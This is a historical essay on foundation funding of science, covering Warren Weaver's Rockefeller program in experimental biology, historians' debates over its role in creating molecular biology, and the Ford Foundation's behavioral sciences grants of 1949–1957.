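Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism." He believed research went wrong when outsiders chose a laboratory's problems, and he saw this already happening in government and industry. William Howell, a retired physiologist at Johns Hopkins, shared some of Dakin's worry but also did not want the foundation to follow scientific fashion. He favored long-range goals and endowments for a few strong institutions, which was close to what Wickliffe Rose had done.

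Fosdick told a fellow committee member that he had got very little from these reports. He thought the quarrel over planned research had been settled in 1928. But he had doubts of his own, and that March he had invited Weaver to his home and warned him against overselling the program to the trustees and supporting "bizarre" projects. So he asked for another opinion from David Edsall, dean of the Harvard Medical School and a trustee who had consistently supported Weaver.

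Edsall believed in applying physics and chemistry to biology but saw no dependable evidence that a large effort would produce quick results. He expected a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that would probably be of profound importance within a few decades, but he doubted that it would promptly solve any very important problem. He advised backing good projects, even expensive or risky ones, but advised against launching a comprehensive plan in the hope that money alone would produce large results.

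Edsall's forecast has held up best. In the 1958 report, 24 years later, Weaver wrote that biologists were only just learning the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Enthusiasm for hormone therapy, one of the program's early selling points, was fading by the mid-1930s. Flexner's warning about scientists who choose their work according to the funding available is harder to test, though Fosdick conceded in his own report that a foundation had the power to influence them this way and might use it badly.

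In December 1934 Fosdick kept the program and told the officers to proceed with "a detached and healthy kind of skepticism." He also ordered the foundation to end its older general programs as fast as it decently could, cut fellowships outside its special subjects, and abolish the research funds that universities had been free to spend as they liked. For the time being, it would not increase the budget or take on large projects. Most of these cuts fell on money that other people allocated, so the officers controlled a larger share of what remained. The review thus led to more management of science, although Flexner and Dakin had asked for less. Weaver understood this at once and treated the report as permission to concentrate.

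### How Weaver ranked the fields

Mason retired in 1936 and Fosdick succeeded him. The next year Fosdick gave Gregg the research on hormones and sex that Weaver had been sharing with him, and Weaver was rather relieved to lose subjects that had become unfashionable. Within a week of the trustees' approval, Weaver asked for organic and physical chemistry instead, arguing that since his program had narrowed in one area, it ought to widen in others.

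Weaver's reports from 1936 to 1938 show that he looked for fields with some past success and a good deal of obvious potential. He did not want a field so poor that results would take a huge investment, or one so well supplied that more money would make little difference.

| Field | Weaver's judgment | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | Well established, with great scope for physical techniques | Made it his first choice |
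| Genetics and cell physiology | Well established, with problems ready for chemical methods | Ranked them next, but saw mammalian genetics as a long-term prospect |
| Embryology | Small and healthy, but not ready for chemical and X-ray analysis | Let it stay small |
| Nutrition | Important, but government and drug companies already paid for it | Kept to the biochemistry of vitamins |
| Biophysics | An "orphan subject" without departments or secure jobs | Declined to build it up |

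Weaver stayed out of most nutrition research because his money would have made little difference there. Biophysics, by contrast, lacked an agreed set of problems, outstanding investigators and academic standing, and able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they could not expect a permanent job. To establish the field, a funder would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories, and recruit and train people systematically. In 1938 the foundation was unwilling to do that, and Weaver recommended biophysics to another, newly created foundation as something for donors with faith and patience.

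At the height of his program, Weaver turned down the task that most resembled founding a field from nothing. Most of what became molecular biology came from people who already had posts in chemistry, physics or biology departments, and Weaver changed what some of them worked on. This was cheaper and faster than creating departments, but it depended on universities already paying these people's salaries. In 1936 he complained that the weakness of American organic chemistry was holding back the whole program, and that the country had fewer leaders in the subject than fingers on one hand. His three-year project grants could do little about that. Late that year, as the economy recovered, he told a colleague to look again for chances to make larger institutional grants, like one the trustees were then considering for the chemistry departments at Oxford.

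By October 1938 Weaver was also proposing systematic surveys of whole fields. He wanted to start with biochemistry, which he thought important enough for two overlapping surveys, one by a biochemist and one by an organic chemist. He planned to cover genetics and cell physiology next.

The trustees reviewed the program again in 1938, and this time the review went smoothly. The outside experts were uneasy with the name "experimental biology" but approved of everything else, and the trustees were delighted. This is weaker evidence of the program's quality than it sounds, because Kohler describes Weaver guiding the committee through its work, whereas a skeptic had led the experts in 1934. But the program also had four more years of results by 1938, and the officers now regularly told the trustees about what they were voting for.

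### How much of the money went to molecular biology

In the Rockefeller Foundation report for 1958, Weaver counted $88.3 million in appropriations from 1932 through 1958. Experimental biology received $48.9 million, or 55 percent, while agriculture received 32 percent and virus research 5.5 percent. Accounts of the program often put molecular biology's share of the division's budget at about 80 percent. That figure may come from leaving out agriculture, which raises experimental biology's share to about 82 percent.

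But Weaver used "experimental biology" broadly. Of the $48.9 million, $23.4 million was basic support for biology as a whole. Another $14.4 million went to work that joined biology to chemistry, physics or mathematics. The remaining $11.1 million went to subjects such as genetics and physiology, and some of that work was certainly molecular. Counting both of these last two categories as molecular biology gives $25.5 million, which is 29 percent of the total, or 43 percent with agriculture excluded. Basic support also paid for some molecular work, at Caltech for example, so the true share could be higher, but these categories don't show by how much. The 80 percent figure is reasonable for experimental biology with agriculture excluded, but the accounts don't support it for molecular biology proper.

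In his autobiography, which Rees quotes, Weaver put the cost of the experimental biology program at roughly ninety million dollars. This is the same $88.3 million total, rounded, so it also includes the improvement of Mexican corn.

The label could be applied even more loosely. *1940 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013), a reposted summary of the foundation's grants, describes the natural sciences program as almost entirely experimental biology, but the first example it lists is $1,150,000 for a giant cyclotron.

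### The cyclotron and the bomb

A cyclotron uses a magnet and a rapidly alternating voltage to accelerate charged particles in a widening spiral until they are fast enough to break into atomic nuclei. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already received $80,000 from Rockefeller in 1938 and 1939 for a 60-inch machine, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The 1940 grant was for a 184-inch machine. It was worth about $28 million in today's money and nearly equaled the natural sciences division's total appropriations for the following year, which were $1,271,000 according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1941* (1941). Berkeley Lab gives the grant as $1.4 million, but the foundation's records list a lower figure.

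Cyclotrons were useful to biology because they could make radioactive isotopes for experiments like Hevesy's and radiation for medical research. But funding a machine this large was hard to reconcile with Weaver's principle that physics could progress without the foundation's help. The program's rules did allow exceptional opportunities outside its main subject, and Lawrence was a very persuasive applicant.

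Lawrence then realized that the machine's magnet, which weighed more than 4,000 tons, could help separate uranium 235, the form of uranium needed for an atomic bomb. He asked Weaver for another $60,000 to finish it faster. When he began to explain why, Weaver stopped him, because he had already guessed the reason and would have no secret to keep if nobody told him officially. Weaver told Fosdick his guess, and they asked the trustees for the money without being able to say what it was for. The trustees took their word that it was needed.

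The magnet was ready in May 1942. Lawrence's team used it to show that uranium 235 could be separated in larger quantities, and the government then took over the work. In August 1945 Lawrence wrote to thank Weaver for the foundation's "vital part" in the bomb. He later told Fosdick that there would have been no bomb without Rockefeller. Lawrence was a grateful grantee and so not the best judge of that, but his claim is stronger on timing, because the magnet already existed when the government needed it. The foundation also counted 23 scientists on the bomb project who had held Rockefeller grants or fellowships, most of them from the 1920s and 1930s, when nobody could have known where the work would lead.

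Fosdick was appalled and wrote to Weaver that his conscience was "deeply troubled" and that the United States had made the bomb respectable. Weaver, who had spent the war running weapons research for the government, replied that somebody was going to build it and the only question was which country would be first. He was less sure that the United States should have used it, but he thought there was a better than even chance that its use had shortened the war and saved lives and would push the world toward peace.

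After the war the foundation moved away from experimental physics and put more money into the social sciences, which received more than any other division between 1946 and 1951. It paid $25,000 for a conference on the social implications of the atomic bomb and later supported surveys of public opinion about it. The Archive Center attributes the retreat from physics partly to the discovery that a funder cannot control how the work it pays for is used. Another reason was that the government was now spending so heavily on physics that the foundation's money would have made little difference.

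### Leaving for agriculture

The same thing was happening, more slowly, in biology. After 1945 American biologists could apply to the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission, military research offices, charities for particular diseases and, from 1950, the National Science Foundation. In fiscal year 1957 the federal government committed $278 million to the life sciences. Adjusted for inflation, that was more than sixty times Weaver's initial annual budget.

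War and defense contributed more to the growth in federal science funding than the discoveries of Rockefeller's grantees did. Federal money was rising across the sciences, and the physical sciences received more than twice as much as the life sciences. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits rapid progress in molecular biology with attracting the successor funders, which may be true of some individual programs but cannot explain most of the growth. Weaver showed foresight in noticing that the new money had made his old kind of grant less useful, and in planning how to stop making such grants.

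From about 1951 Weaver cut back project support in the United States. About half a dozen groups or departments with a long connection to the foundation received fairly large "definitive final grants." For a larger number of outstanding scientists, he introduced flexible grants lasting five or seven years. The scientist could spend the money on any part of the research and draw up to about 1.5 times the annual average in any one year. A grant of $70,000 over seven years, for example, would average $10,000 a year, but the scientist could take $15,000 in a year when another grant ran out. Unspent money stayed available, so scientists didn't have to rush to spend it before a deadline.

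These grants were meant to supplement government money. A laboratory with several short federal grants might have to promise a young researcher a salary months before the next grant came through. With a Rockefeller grant in reserve, it could make that promise, often without ever spending the reserve. Weaver compared this money to mortar between bricks. In the 1930s a shortage of money had pushed him to fund mainly specific projects. Now that federal agencies were funding those projects, he offered the best scientists some freedom from project-based funding.

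The foundation continued to fund biology after 1951, the year histories usually give as the end of the program. Weaver still counted experimental biology as a current program in 1958, when the foundation was supporting crystallography at Oxford and electron microscopy at Brussels. The foundation also made occasional grants outside biology, including one toward a 1956 workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College.

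The foundation had begun turning to agriculture ten years before the cutback. In 1941 it sent a team of specialists to Mexico to see whether it could help with farming there, and the Mexican government then invited it to collaborate. The program started in 1943 with one Rockefeller scientist and one Mexican associate. It cost $10,000, $30,000 and $20,000 in its first three years and nearly $200,000 in the fourth. By 1958 the foundation had 18 staff members in Mexico working with about 104 Mexican associates, and it had begun similar programs in Colombia, Chile and India.

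In this program, unlike with its project grants, the foundation employed the scientists itself, worked inside Mexico's agriculture ministry and aimed to increase harvests of basic foods. Weaver urged the change, and the Archive Center explains that agriculture stayed in his division because plant breeding could draw on biological research. In the early years it drew mainly on older research. To improve the bean crop, for example, the staff gathered about two thousand collections from across the Americas, planted them in test plots, kept the best varieties and began crossing them. They also bred wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, while the government expanded irrigation and the supply of fertilizer. Mexico was importing more than 300,000 tons of wheat a year when the work began, and in 1955 its officials announced that it would soon need no imports.

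## Did Rockefeller money create molecular biology?

In his 1970 autobiography, which Rees quotes, Weaver called the foundation's support vital in encouraging and accelerating molecular biology "and even in initiating" it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* goes further, crediting the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly." Historians tend to put it more loosely. According to *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, they have repeatedly given philanthropy, and Weaver above all, a vital role in setting the stage for what became molecular biology.

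The question is hard to answer partly because "molecular biology" has two meanings. It can mean a way of studying living things through their molecules, with instruments borrowed from physics and chemistry, which was already spreading in the 1930s. It can also mean a discipline, with institutes, professors and students who call themselves molecular biologists, little of which existed before about 1960. Rockefeller has a strong claim to have helped spread the methods and a much weaker claim to have created the discipline.

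### A manager without a laboratory

Kohler's 1976 article is mainly about Weaver's job. Kohler argues that Weaver created the role of "manager of science," someone who sets priorities across a large area of research, looks for weak points and finds people to work on them, without supervising anyone's experiments. Directors of industrial laboratories did something similar, but they employed their scientists, whereas the scientists Weaver funded worked for universities. Kohler finds the nearest parallel in Walter Fletcher, who ran Britain's Medical Research Council at about the same time.

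In the United States, George Ellery Hale had wanted the National Research Council to do this job with government money. His plan failed because he would not accept the accountability that came with the money and the government preferred its own scientific bureaus. The federal agencies that funded science after the war had far more to spend than Weaver, but their directors had less discretion because the agencies were large and used peer review, in which other scientists judge the proposals.

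Kohler thinks the role had deep roots in the way the foundation worked, but that the choice of field was an accident of who got the post, since other fields were still possible between 1929 and 1932. Herman Spoehr, the plant physiologist who resigned in 1931, had planned to support research on energy and photosynthesis, centered on enzymes, vitamins and other substances that act in cells. If he had stayed, the foundation would probably still have funded American biochemistry, but with more money for botany and less for ultracentrifuges. Molecular biology would very likely still have emerged by 1960, because geneticists and chemists were already moving toward it.

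Kohler claims that Weaver influenced existing disciplines, above all biochemistry, where he backed outsiders who knew how to use the new instruments. On this account, Weaver changed who did the work and how they did it, but he needn't have founded a new discipline.

### Abir-Am's objection

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view that Rockefeller's policies of the 1930s had been central to the rise of molecular biology in the 1960s. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was changing between 1930 and 1960. But she thought its policy was to move techniques from physics and chemistry into biology by funding well-chosen scientists who were also good administrators. She called this the "colonization"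 of biology by physics and thought it was designed to get quick results. The policy may well have hastened the study of life at the molecular level, but it does not follow that it helped to build a new discipline.

Moving an instrument into a new field is different from creating a discipline. A biochemist who receives an ultracentrifuge can start weighing proteins the next month and still be a biochemist, with the same department, students and journals. A discipline exists only if universities create posts in it and people want the title. Weaver's refusal to build up biophysics, which needed spending on such posts, supports Abir-Am on this point.

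The dates also support her argument. Europe's first institutes of molecular biology appeared only around 1960, almost thirty years after Weaver started, and governments played a large part in creating them. In France, for example, Charles de Gaulle's government set up an agency for scientific research after he took office in 1958. According to García Deister, the agency chose the biochemist Jacques Monod and his colleagues at the Pasteur Institute to advise on a program to promote molecular biology. By then government money had reduced private foundations to a minor role in the United States as well.

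But a long delay is not conclusive. A scientist who won a Rockefeller fellowship at 28 in 1936 would have been 52 in 1960, about the right age to direct an institute. The foundation could have trained many of the people for whom governments later built laboratories. That would be a real but indirect contribution to the discipline, and one that nobody in Weaver's office had planned.

"Colonization" also poorly describes some of the collaborations Weaver supported. In the Netherlands he funded a joint group under Leonard Ornstein, a physicist at Utrecht, and Albert Kluyver, a microbiologist at Delft. One of Weaver's officers reported in July 1935 that the biologists had at first been "very much lost" in Ornstein's laboratory, and the physicists just as confused about the biology. Kluyver told him that relations were now excellent, and that Ornstein's constant checks on his light sources had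 taught him something about accuracy. A similar project at Chicago sometimes lacked a biologist, and its research suffered. In both places the equipment came from physics, but the work also needed biologists with questions of their own.

Abir-Am still thought the foundation was important. Her later article, *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (Abir-Am 2010), describes it as enjoying "solitary splendor" between the wars, when it supported research in more than twenty European countries. Many European governments were bankrupt and American foreign policy was isolationist, so the foundation filled a vacuum. It chose promising people and institutions carefully and concentrated on particular areas of research. After 1945, she argues, it failed to adapt to having many other patrons around it, and it eventually gave up this kind of science policy.

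Rockefeller money probably made the most difference to scientists with few other funders, such as a physiologist in Copenhagen or Uppsala who needed a new machine in 1934. It probably mattered less to an American biochemist in 1950, who could apply to several federal agencies.

### Did the foundation choose tools or questions?

Four historians replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Robert Olby discussed the cases of Linus Pauling and William Astbury, who used X-rays to study large biological molecules, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded or failed. John Fuerst and Edward Yoxen disputed Abir-Am's emphasis on techniques. Fuerst argued that physics also determined which problems molecular biologists regarded as theirs. Yoxen held that the foundation looked for measurable phenomena common to all organisms and organized its grants around them. In his view this changed what biologists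 would accept as an explanation, so that a problem already described in terms of molecules would get a molecular solution.

If Fuerst and Yoxen were right, the foundation's influence would have been much deeper than a list of equipment suggests. Abir-Am replied that they had mistaken the foundation's philosophy, which she considered a slightly old-fashioned positivism, for its practice. Weaver and his colleagues may have believed that physics would eventually explain life, but that doesn't show this belief decided who got a grant.

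Weaver's ranking of the sciences mostly supports her, because he began with the techniques and favored the fields that were ready to use them. In a 1991 book that García Deister quotes, Kohler similarly wrote that Weaver mainly wanted to help individuals with an interdisciplinary way of doing science, and that solving particular problems came second. But tools and questions are hard to keep separate for long, because someone who has spent a year getting an ultracentrifuge to work will tend to ask questions that can be answered with one.

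García Deister thinks Abir-Am did not go far enough. Abir-Am disputed that the foundation created molecular biology, but she did not challenge the idea that it had identified biology's fundamental problems and paid people to solve them. García Deister tests this idea by looking at gene regulation, which many histories treat as one of those problems.

In 1961 Monod and François Jacob, also at the Pasteur Institute, published a model of how a bacterium turns genes on and off. *Escherichia coli* needs certain proteins to take in and digest lactose, a sugar. When there is no lactose, another protein, called the repressor, binds to the DNA near the genes for these proteins and keeps those genes off. When lactose appears, it attaches to the repressor and disables it, and the cell begins to make the proteins. Jacob and Monod called the group of genes controlled together in this way an operon.

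Monod was studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when the sugar it acts on is present. Jacob, on a different floor, was studying viruses that lie dormant inside another species of bacterium. Nobody had asked them to work on gene regulation. It became a definite question that could be studied in molecules only in the late 1950s, when they realized that their results could be two examples of the same thing. Pauling's 1945 proposal to Rockefeller, for fifteen years of research costing $6 million, did not include it in its list of biology's great problems. Rockefeller's role in this case was to supply equipment, especially in the mid-1950s, after Monod became head of a department.

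The case is a good argument against crediting the foundation with foresight, but it is a single case, and García Deister's own evidence about Pauling's proposal partly supports the opposite view. Protein research was central to that proposal. Weaver believed proteins were involved in almost every vital process, and they became central to his program. So for proteins, the foundation seems to have backed a research problem as well as a set of instruments.

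Rockefeller money may also have helped Jacob indirectly. His experimental methods owed a good deal to the "phage group," scientists who studied viruses that infect bacteria, and particularly to its members at Caltech. Their leader was Max Delbrück, a physicist whom Rockefeller had helped to move into biology in 1937. Some of the money therefore probably did contribute to the discovery of the operon, but in a way that no officer could have predicted.

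### Kay and the "science of man"

The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), credited the foundation with much more influence than Abir-Am had and judged it more harshly. She argued that leading scientists and their sponsors steered molecular biology toward a shared vision of science and society. In her account, the foundation's vision included social control, since experts might learn to manage human behavior if biologists could find its physical basis.

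Much in the foundation's files supports her. In the February 1934 report that held out the prospect of breeding "superior men," Weaver also hoped for enough knowledge of vital processes "to rationalize human behavior," and asked whether scientists could create "a new science of Man." He wrote that direction and leadership were mostly lacking and that the foundation had a unique chance to supply them. The foundation's interest went beyond Weaver. A paper for a trustees' meeting in April 1933 referred to promoting "procedures in the rationalization of life." In the 1920s another Rockefeller officer, Edwin Embree, began a program in "human biology" that covered human heredity and race, and made a large grant to the biologist Raymond Pearl for work that included studies of racial hybrids.

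Kohler's earlier account supports a different reading of the same documents. Embree's program ended in the 1928 reorganization, partly because it dealt with controversial subjects. Kohler thinks that "psychobiology," the label Weaver shared with the medical division, gave Weaver's vulnerable program "administrative shelter" while physical science was unpopular. Weaver later gave up the research on hormones and sex without regret, and genetics accounted for the fewest of his early projects. He would have spent the money differently if he had been seriously trying to breed better people.

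But this does not refute Kay's argument. Weaver used that language because he expected it to appeal to the trustees, and they approved the money. Social control may therefore help explain why the program existed, even if it explains little about which experiments Weaver chose. It is much harder to show that it also influenced what biologists came to think life was, as Kay believed. Pauling worked on the structure of proteins, which chemists had good reasons to study even if they had no interest in reforming mankind.

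### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

People who think the program was a triumph often cite the number of Nobel Prizes won by beneficiaries of the Rockefeller Foundation. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* quotes a version in which they won 15 of the 18 prizes that went to molecular biology between 1954 and 1965.

The number comes from the geneticist George Beadle. Rees reports that in the late 1960s Beadle identified eighteen Nobel laureates from those years who had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology, and found that fifteen had received help from Rockefeller. Beadle counted laureates, several of whom shared prizes. Jacob and Monod, for instance, shared the 1965 prize with their colleague André Lwoff.

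Beadle had also received Rockefeller money himself, for his early research and for his later work with Edward Tatum on the chemistry of genes. The work with Tatum earned them a share of the 1958 prize, so he was presumably one of the fifteen laureates he counted. His count starts in 1954, the year Pauling won the chemistry prize. Pauling's first Rockefeller grant came before Weaver arrived, so even a correct total would not measure Weaver's judgment alone. Beadle's count may still be right, but it is a fair example of a trend Abir-Am warned about in 1985, in which prizewinners and official spokesmen increasingly decided where molecular biology had come from and who its heroes were.

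Weaver anticipated the objection that any rich foundation can give money to famous scientists. He replied that the fifteen laureates had received their help, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. This shows that the foundation mostly wasn't picking scientists who were already famous, but not that its help made any difference, because an officer who can recognize talent early will fund future laureates even if the grants are useless.

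Suppose a field has 1,000 young scientists, 100 of them exceptional. A foundation visits enough laboratories to find all 100 and gives each a grant. Twenty years later, 15 of the 100 have won Nobel Prizes, as have 3 of the other 900. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Grants have no effect | Grants triple the chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for an exceptional scientist without a grant | 15% | 5% |
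| Chance for an exceptional scientist with a grant | 15% | 15% |
| Laureates among the 100 grantees | 15 | 15 |
| Laureates among the other 900 | 3 | 3 |
| Laureates the grants produced | 0 | 10 |

An observer would count 15 out of 18 in both worlds, with the same nineteen-year lead. The number that matters is in the top row, and nobody can observe it because all the exceptional scientists got grants. Estimating it would require finding similar scientists who did not get grants. The total number of laureates doesn't help either, since the prize committees would have given most of the medals to someone even without the grants.

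Rockefeller was also one of the largest patrons of academic science before the war, so many good biologists would have received some Rockefeller money regardless of what the money achieved. Beadle's count, as Rees reports it, doesn't distinguish a one-year fellowship from a decade of support.

Larger counts have the same problem. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Medical Philanthropy Sprouts 61 Nobel Prizes* reports that 47 laureates in medicine and related fields had significant support from Rockefeller philanthropy before they won, but that support could have come after the prizewinning work. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* includes two such cases. Karl Landsteiner won in 1930 for discovering human blood groups, which he had done by 1901, but he didn't join the Rockefeller Institute until 1922. Otto Warburg won in 1931 for work he had done before the foundation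 paid for his new institute in 1930.

Fifteen letters from the scientists, each specific about how Rockefeller's support affected their work, would be better evidence than the fraction. Delbrück, who won a Nobel Prize in 1969, wrote one such letter to Weaver in 1967. He said that without Rockefeller's encouragement in 1937, and its support through the mid-1940s, he would "hardly have been able" to make his contributions to biology. He was thanking a patron, and he could not know what he would have done otherwise. But he named a particular moment, when he was a young physicist moving into biology, and a grant could plausibly have changed his career then.

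### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Weaver wanted to change what scientists worked on, and economists have only recently tried to measure how hard that is. According to *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of the research, grants have received less scholarly attention than prizes or patents.

The most direct estimate comes from Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, sometimes sets aside money for a topic it considers neglected and invites applications. Myers studied 453 of these invitations from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. He measured how closely each one resembled scientists' published work and looked at who applied. Larger awards attract more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, and his model accounts for this.

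Myers found that scientists strongly prefer to stay near their current work. According to an American Economic Association summary, they were much more responsive to invitations that closely matched it. The working paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small difference, the funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year.

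Weaver's typical project grant was worth about $170,000 a year in today's money, roughly a sixth of that. Such small grants may have been enough to redirect scientists because most academic scientists had hardly any outside money before the war. Or perhaps Weaver didn't redirect very many of them, and mostly paid people who were already moving his way. In his own 1936 assessment, he admitted that this was true of a good part of the money, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. He may also have asked for an easier kind of change. A physical chemist who switches from studying synthetic particles to proteins can keep the same machine and most of the same skills.

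Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. In the 2018 draft, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. In the published version, he concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. Applicants are therefore also a source of selection, and a funder who ignored this would give the choice of topic too much credit for the results.

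A funder can also influence research by choosing people and leaving them alone. *Incentives and Creativity* compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerated early failure and gave its scientists great freedom, while the NIH grants had short review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance. Because the institute picks promising people, a simple comparison would repeat the mistake in the Nobel count. The study instead gives more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the institute's appointees, and compares how each group's output changed over time. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and the direction of their research also changed. This method is far better than counting winners, but it can't correct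 for promise that only the selection committee could see.

The same could be tried with Weaver's grantees and the chemists and biologists he turned down, if the foundation's files on them are good enough.

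## Ford and the behavioral sciences, 1949–1957

Unlike Warren Weaver, who gave modest sums to scientists whose laboratories he had visited, the Ford Foundation began with a fortune and no program. Henry Ford's death in 1947 left it with 90 percent of the Ford Motor Company's stock, according to Pooley. The foundation had mainly served the Detroit region, and it now had to decide how to use this wealth.

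In the fall of 1948 Karl Compton, a trustee and the president of MIT, recommended H. Rowan Gaither to lead a study of the question. Gaither was a lawyer who had worked for Compton at MIT's wartime radar laboratory and had just turned an Air Force project into the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute. He recruited six academics to cover one subject each, and added a seventh for the humanities after public complaints that he had omitted them. Donald Marquis, the chair of psychology at the University of Michigan, took social science. He had left Yale's Institute of Human Relations for war work.

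The committee held four three-day meetings. At the second, in January 1949, nearly everyone agreed that Ford should work in the social sciences. At Marquis's suggestion, they commissioned a report on funding, which confirmed their expectation that the social sciences were badly short of money. Congress also seemed likely to leave them out of the planned National Science Foundation. The Cold War was another motive. Marquis wrote in a memo that slow progress in understanding human behavior was tolerable in stable times but "could be disastrous" under present conditions.

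Gaither's staff then widened the plan, probably because they had learned how rich the foundation would be. Their final report, from the fall of 1950, proposed work on peace, democracy, the economy, education, and "individual behavior and human relations." The last, Area Five, would supply basic knowledge to the rest. Marquis drew much of his thinking about it from his 1948 address as president of the American Psychological Association, which called for large, planned research programs run by teams from several disciplines. He regarded the traditional social sciences as a blend of common sense, philosophy, history, religion, advice, and "some science."

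### Choosing a name

The committee was uneasy with the term "social science" from the start. Conservatives in Congress kept confusing it with social reform and socialism, and Marquis wanted a label that would separate "hard" research from "soft." The members and staff tried "human relations," "social relations," "social (human) relations" and, by June 1949, "human relations, social organization and human behavior." The first recorded use of "behavioral sciences" at Ford is in Marquis's report of January 1950. The political scientist Arthur Bentley had already used the phrase in 1935, and Clark Hull, at Yale, in 1940. Marquis's friend James Grier Miller adopted it for a committee at the University of Chicago at almost the same time as Ford.

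William McPeak, a former journalist on Gaither's staff, explained the name "behavioral sciences" to the trustees in February 1950. He said "social science" could include lawyers, accountants and public relations advisers, while Ford wanted people who were "becoming more scientific all the time." The new name would also suit psychiatrists and geneticists who studied behavior but would never call themselves social scientists. The trustees approved Area Five.

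McPeak also restricted the name "behavioral sciences" to sociology, anthropology and psychology. Pooley thinks this was a rationalization, since Ford's programs on democracy and the economy already covered political science and economics. At other times the staff used the name for any social science that was rigorous enough. A task list for the summer of 1951 included getting Marquis to write a definition, but there is no evidence that he did. The vagueness caused trouble later, but it also let almost anyone who worked with numbers claim to be a behavioral scientist.

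A foundation's influence is often hard to test, but the spread of a phrase leaves a good record. Pooley counted the articles and reviews in JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals, that contained "behavioral science" or "behavioral sciences."

| Years | Articles and reviews using the term |
|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | Under 15 |
| 1950–1954 | Almost 125 |
| 1955–1959 | 1,130 |
| 1960–1964 | Over 2,000 |
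| 1965–1969 | Over 4,500 |

These raw totals exaggerate the trend a little, because scholars were publishing more every year. But the trend also appears in Google's scanned books after adjusting for the number published. The term hardly appears before 1951 and then becomes more common for two decades.

Pooley also checked whether scholars could have picked up the phrase elsewhere. He marked every item up to 1955 that had any connection to Bentley, Hull, Miller or the philosopher Charles Morris, who had used the phrase in a 1946 book. He never found more than three in a year. The big increase began in 1953, about when articles written after Ford announced its program would have reached print.

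This is much better evidence than the count of Rockefeller's Nobel laureates, because the date of Ford's decision is known and Pooley looked for rival explanations. But it only concerns the term "behavioral sciences." Many of the people who adopted it had met during the war while working on morale and propaganda for the government, and they already shared a taste for statistics, general theory and team research. Ford gave their movement a name and other scholars a financial reason to use it. The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport disliked the term but said in 1955 that he would not object, "lest Cinderella miss her chance to ride in a golden coach."

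### Grants that nobody had requested

Ford made the first Area Five grants in the summer of 1950, before the program had a director or a detailed plan. It gave 13 universities between $100,000 and $300,000 each, about $3 million in all, without waiting for applications. In *Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches* (2018), the political scientist Emily Hauptmann explains that Ford's officers saw little interest in the behavioral sciences at universities and hoped the grants would create some. They encouraged universities to set up new institutes instead of giving the money to existing departments. According to Pooley, each university also had to appoint a committee to study the university's work in the field, and a panel of outside scholars would then review the committee's report.

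Detailed planning began only in the spring of 1951, under Gaither, Marquis and Hans Speier, the head of social science at RAND. That August Ford hired Bernard Berelson, a specialist in mass communication who had run the University of Chicago's library school, to direct the program. The four men revised their plan five times, and the trustees approved it early in 1952, about a year and a half after the first grants.

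By then Ford's staff had guessed that universities were using at least a quarter of the $3 million for purposes the foundation had not intended. Yale and Chicago had spent some of it on routine expenses, and Harvard had spent some on overhead. In 1953 Ford gave five of the universities another $50,000 each for fuller reports. In its report, Michigan described the meaning of "behavioral sciences" as "neither precise nor stable." Berelson later called the self-studies a failure and blamed his own amateurishness. "You can't reform universities in that way," he said. The professors had resented the outside reviewers but thought they had to put up with them to get Ford's money.

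Historians give different totals for the program. *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, also by Hauptmann, puts it at around $24 million from 1951 to 1957, or roughly $300 million today. Pooley gives almost $42 million, a figure from McPeak's 1961 internal review. Neither explains the difference. Either total was very large for a time when federal spending on social research had fallen sharply since the war.

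### Berkeley's $300,000

The University of California, Berkeley, received $300,000 of Ford's 1950 money, worth more than $4 million today. According to *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, Ford's treasurer wrote to the university's president, Robert Sproul, in July and again in September. Berkeley had not applied for a grant and had no program to spend it on, so it did nothing with the money.

By the autumn of 1954, some of Berkeley's social scientists feared that Ford would take the grant back. They already felt poor compared with their colleagues elsewhere. The chancellor, Clark Kerr, warned Sproul that Berelson would soon report on how universities had used their grants, and that Berkeley would have to admit it had not used its own. The warning had little effect, and Berkeley did not begin to spend the money until 1958, a year after Ford had closed the program. Most of it went to a Survey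 Research Center and a center for the integration of social science theory.

Both centers belonged to the university's Institute for Social Science, directed by Herbert Blumer. The institute also gave small grants to professors, and one of the chancellor's assistants advised Blumer to be ready to defend each project to Ford as "behavioral." In 1961 the chair of political science asked for part of the grant money to distribute within his department, and the institute's advisory committee resisted. Blumer also asked the heads of other research centers whether they should try to influence whom the departments hired.

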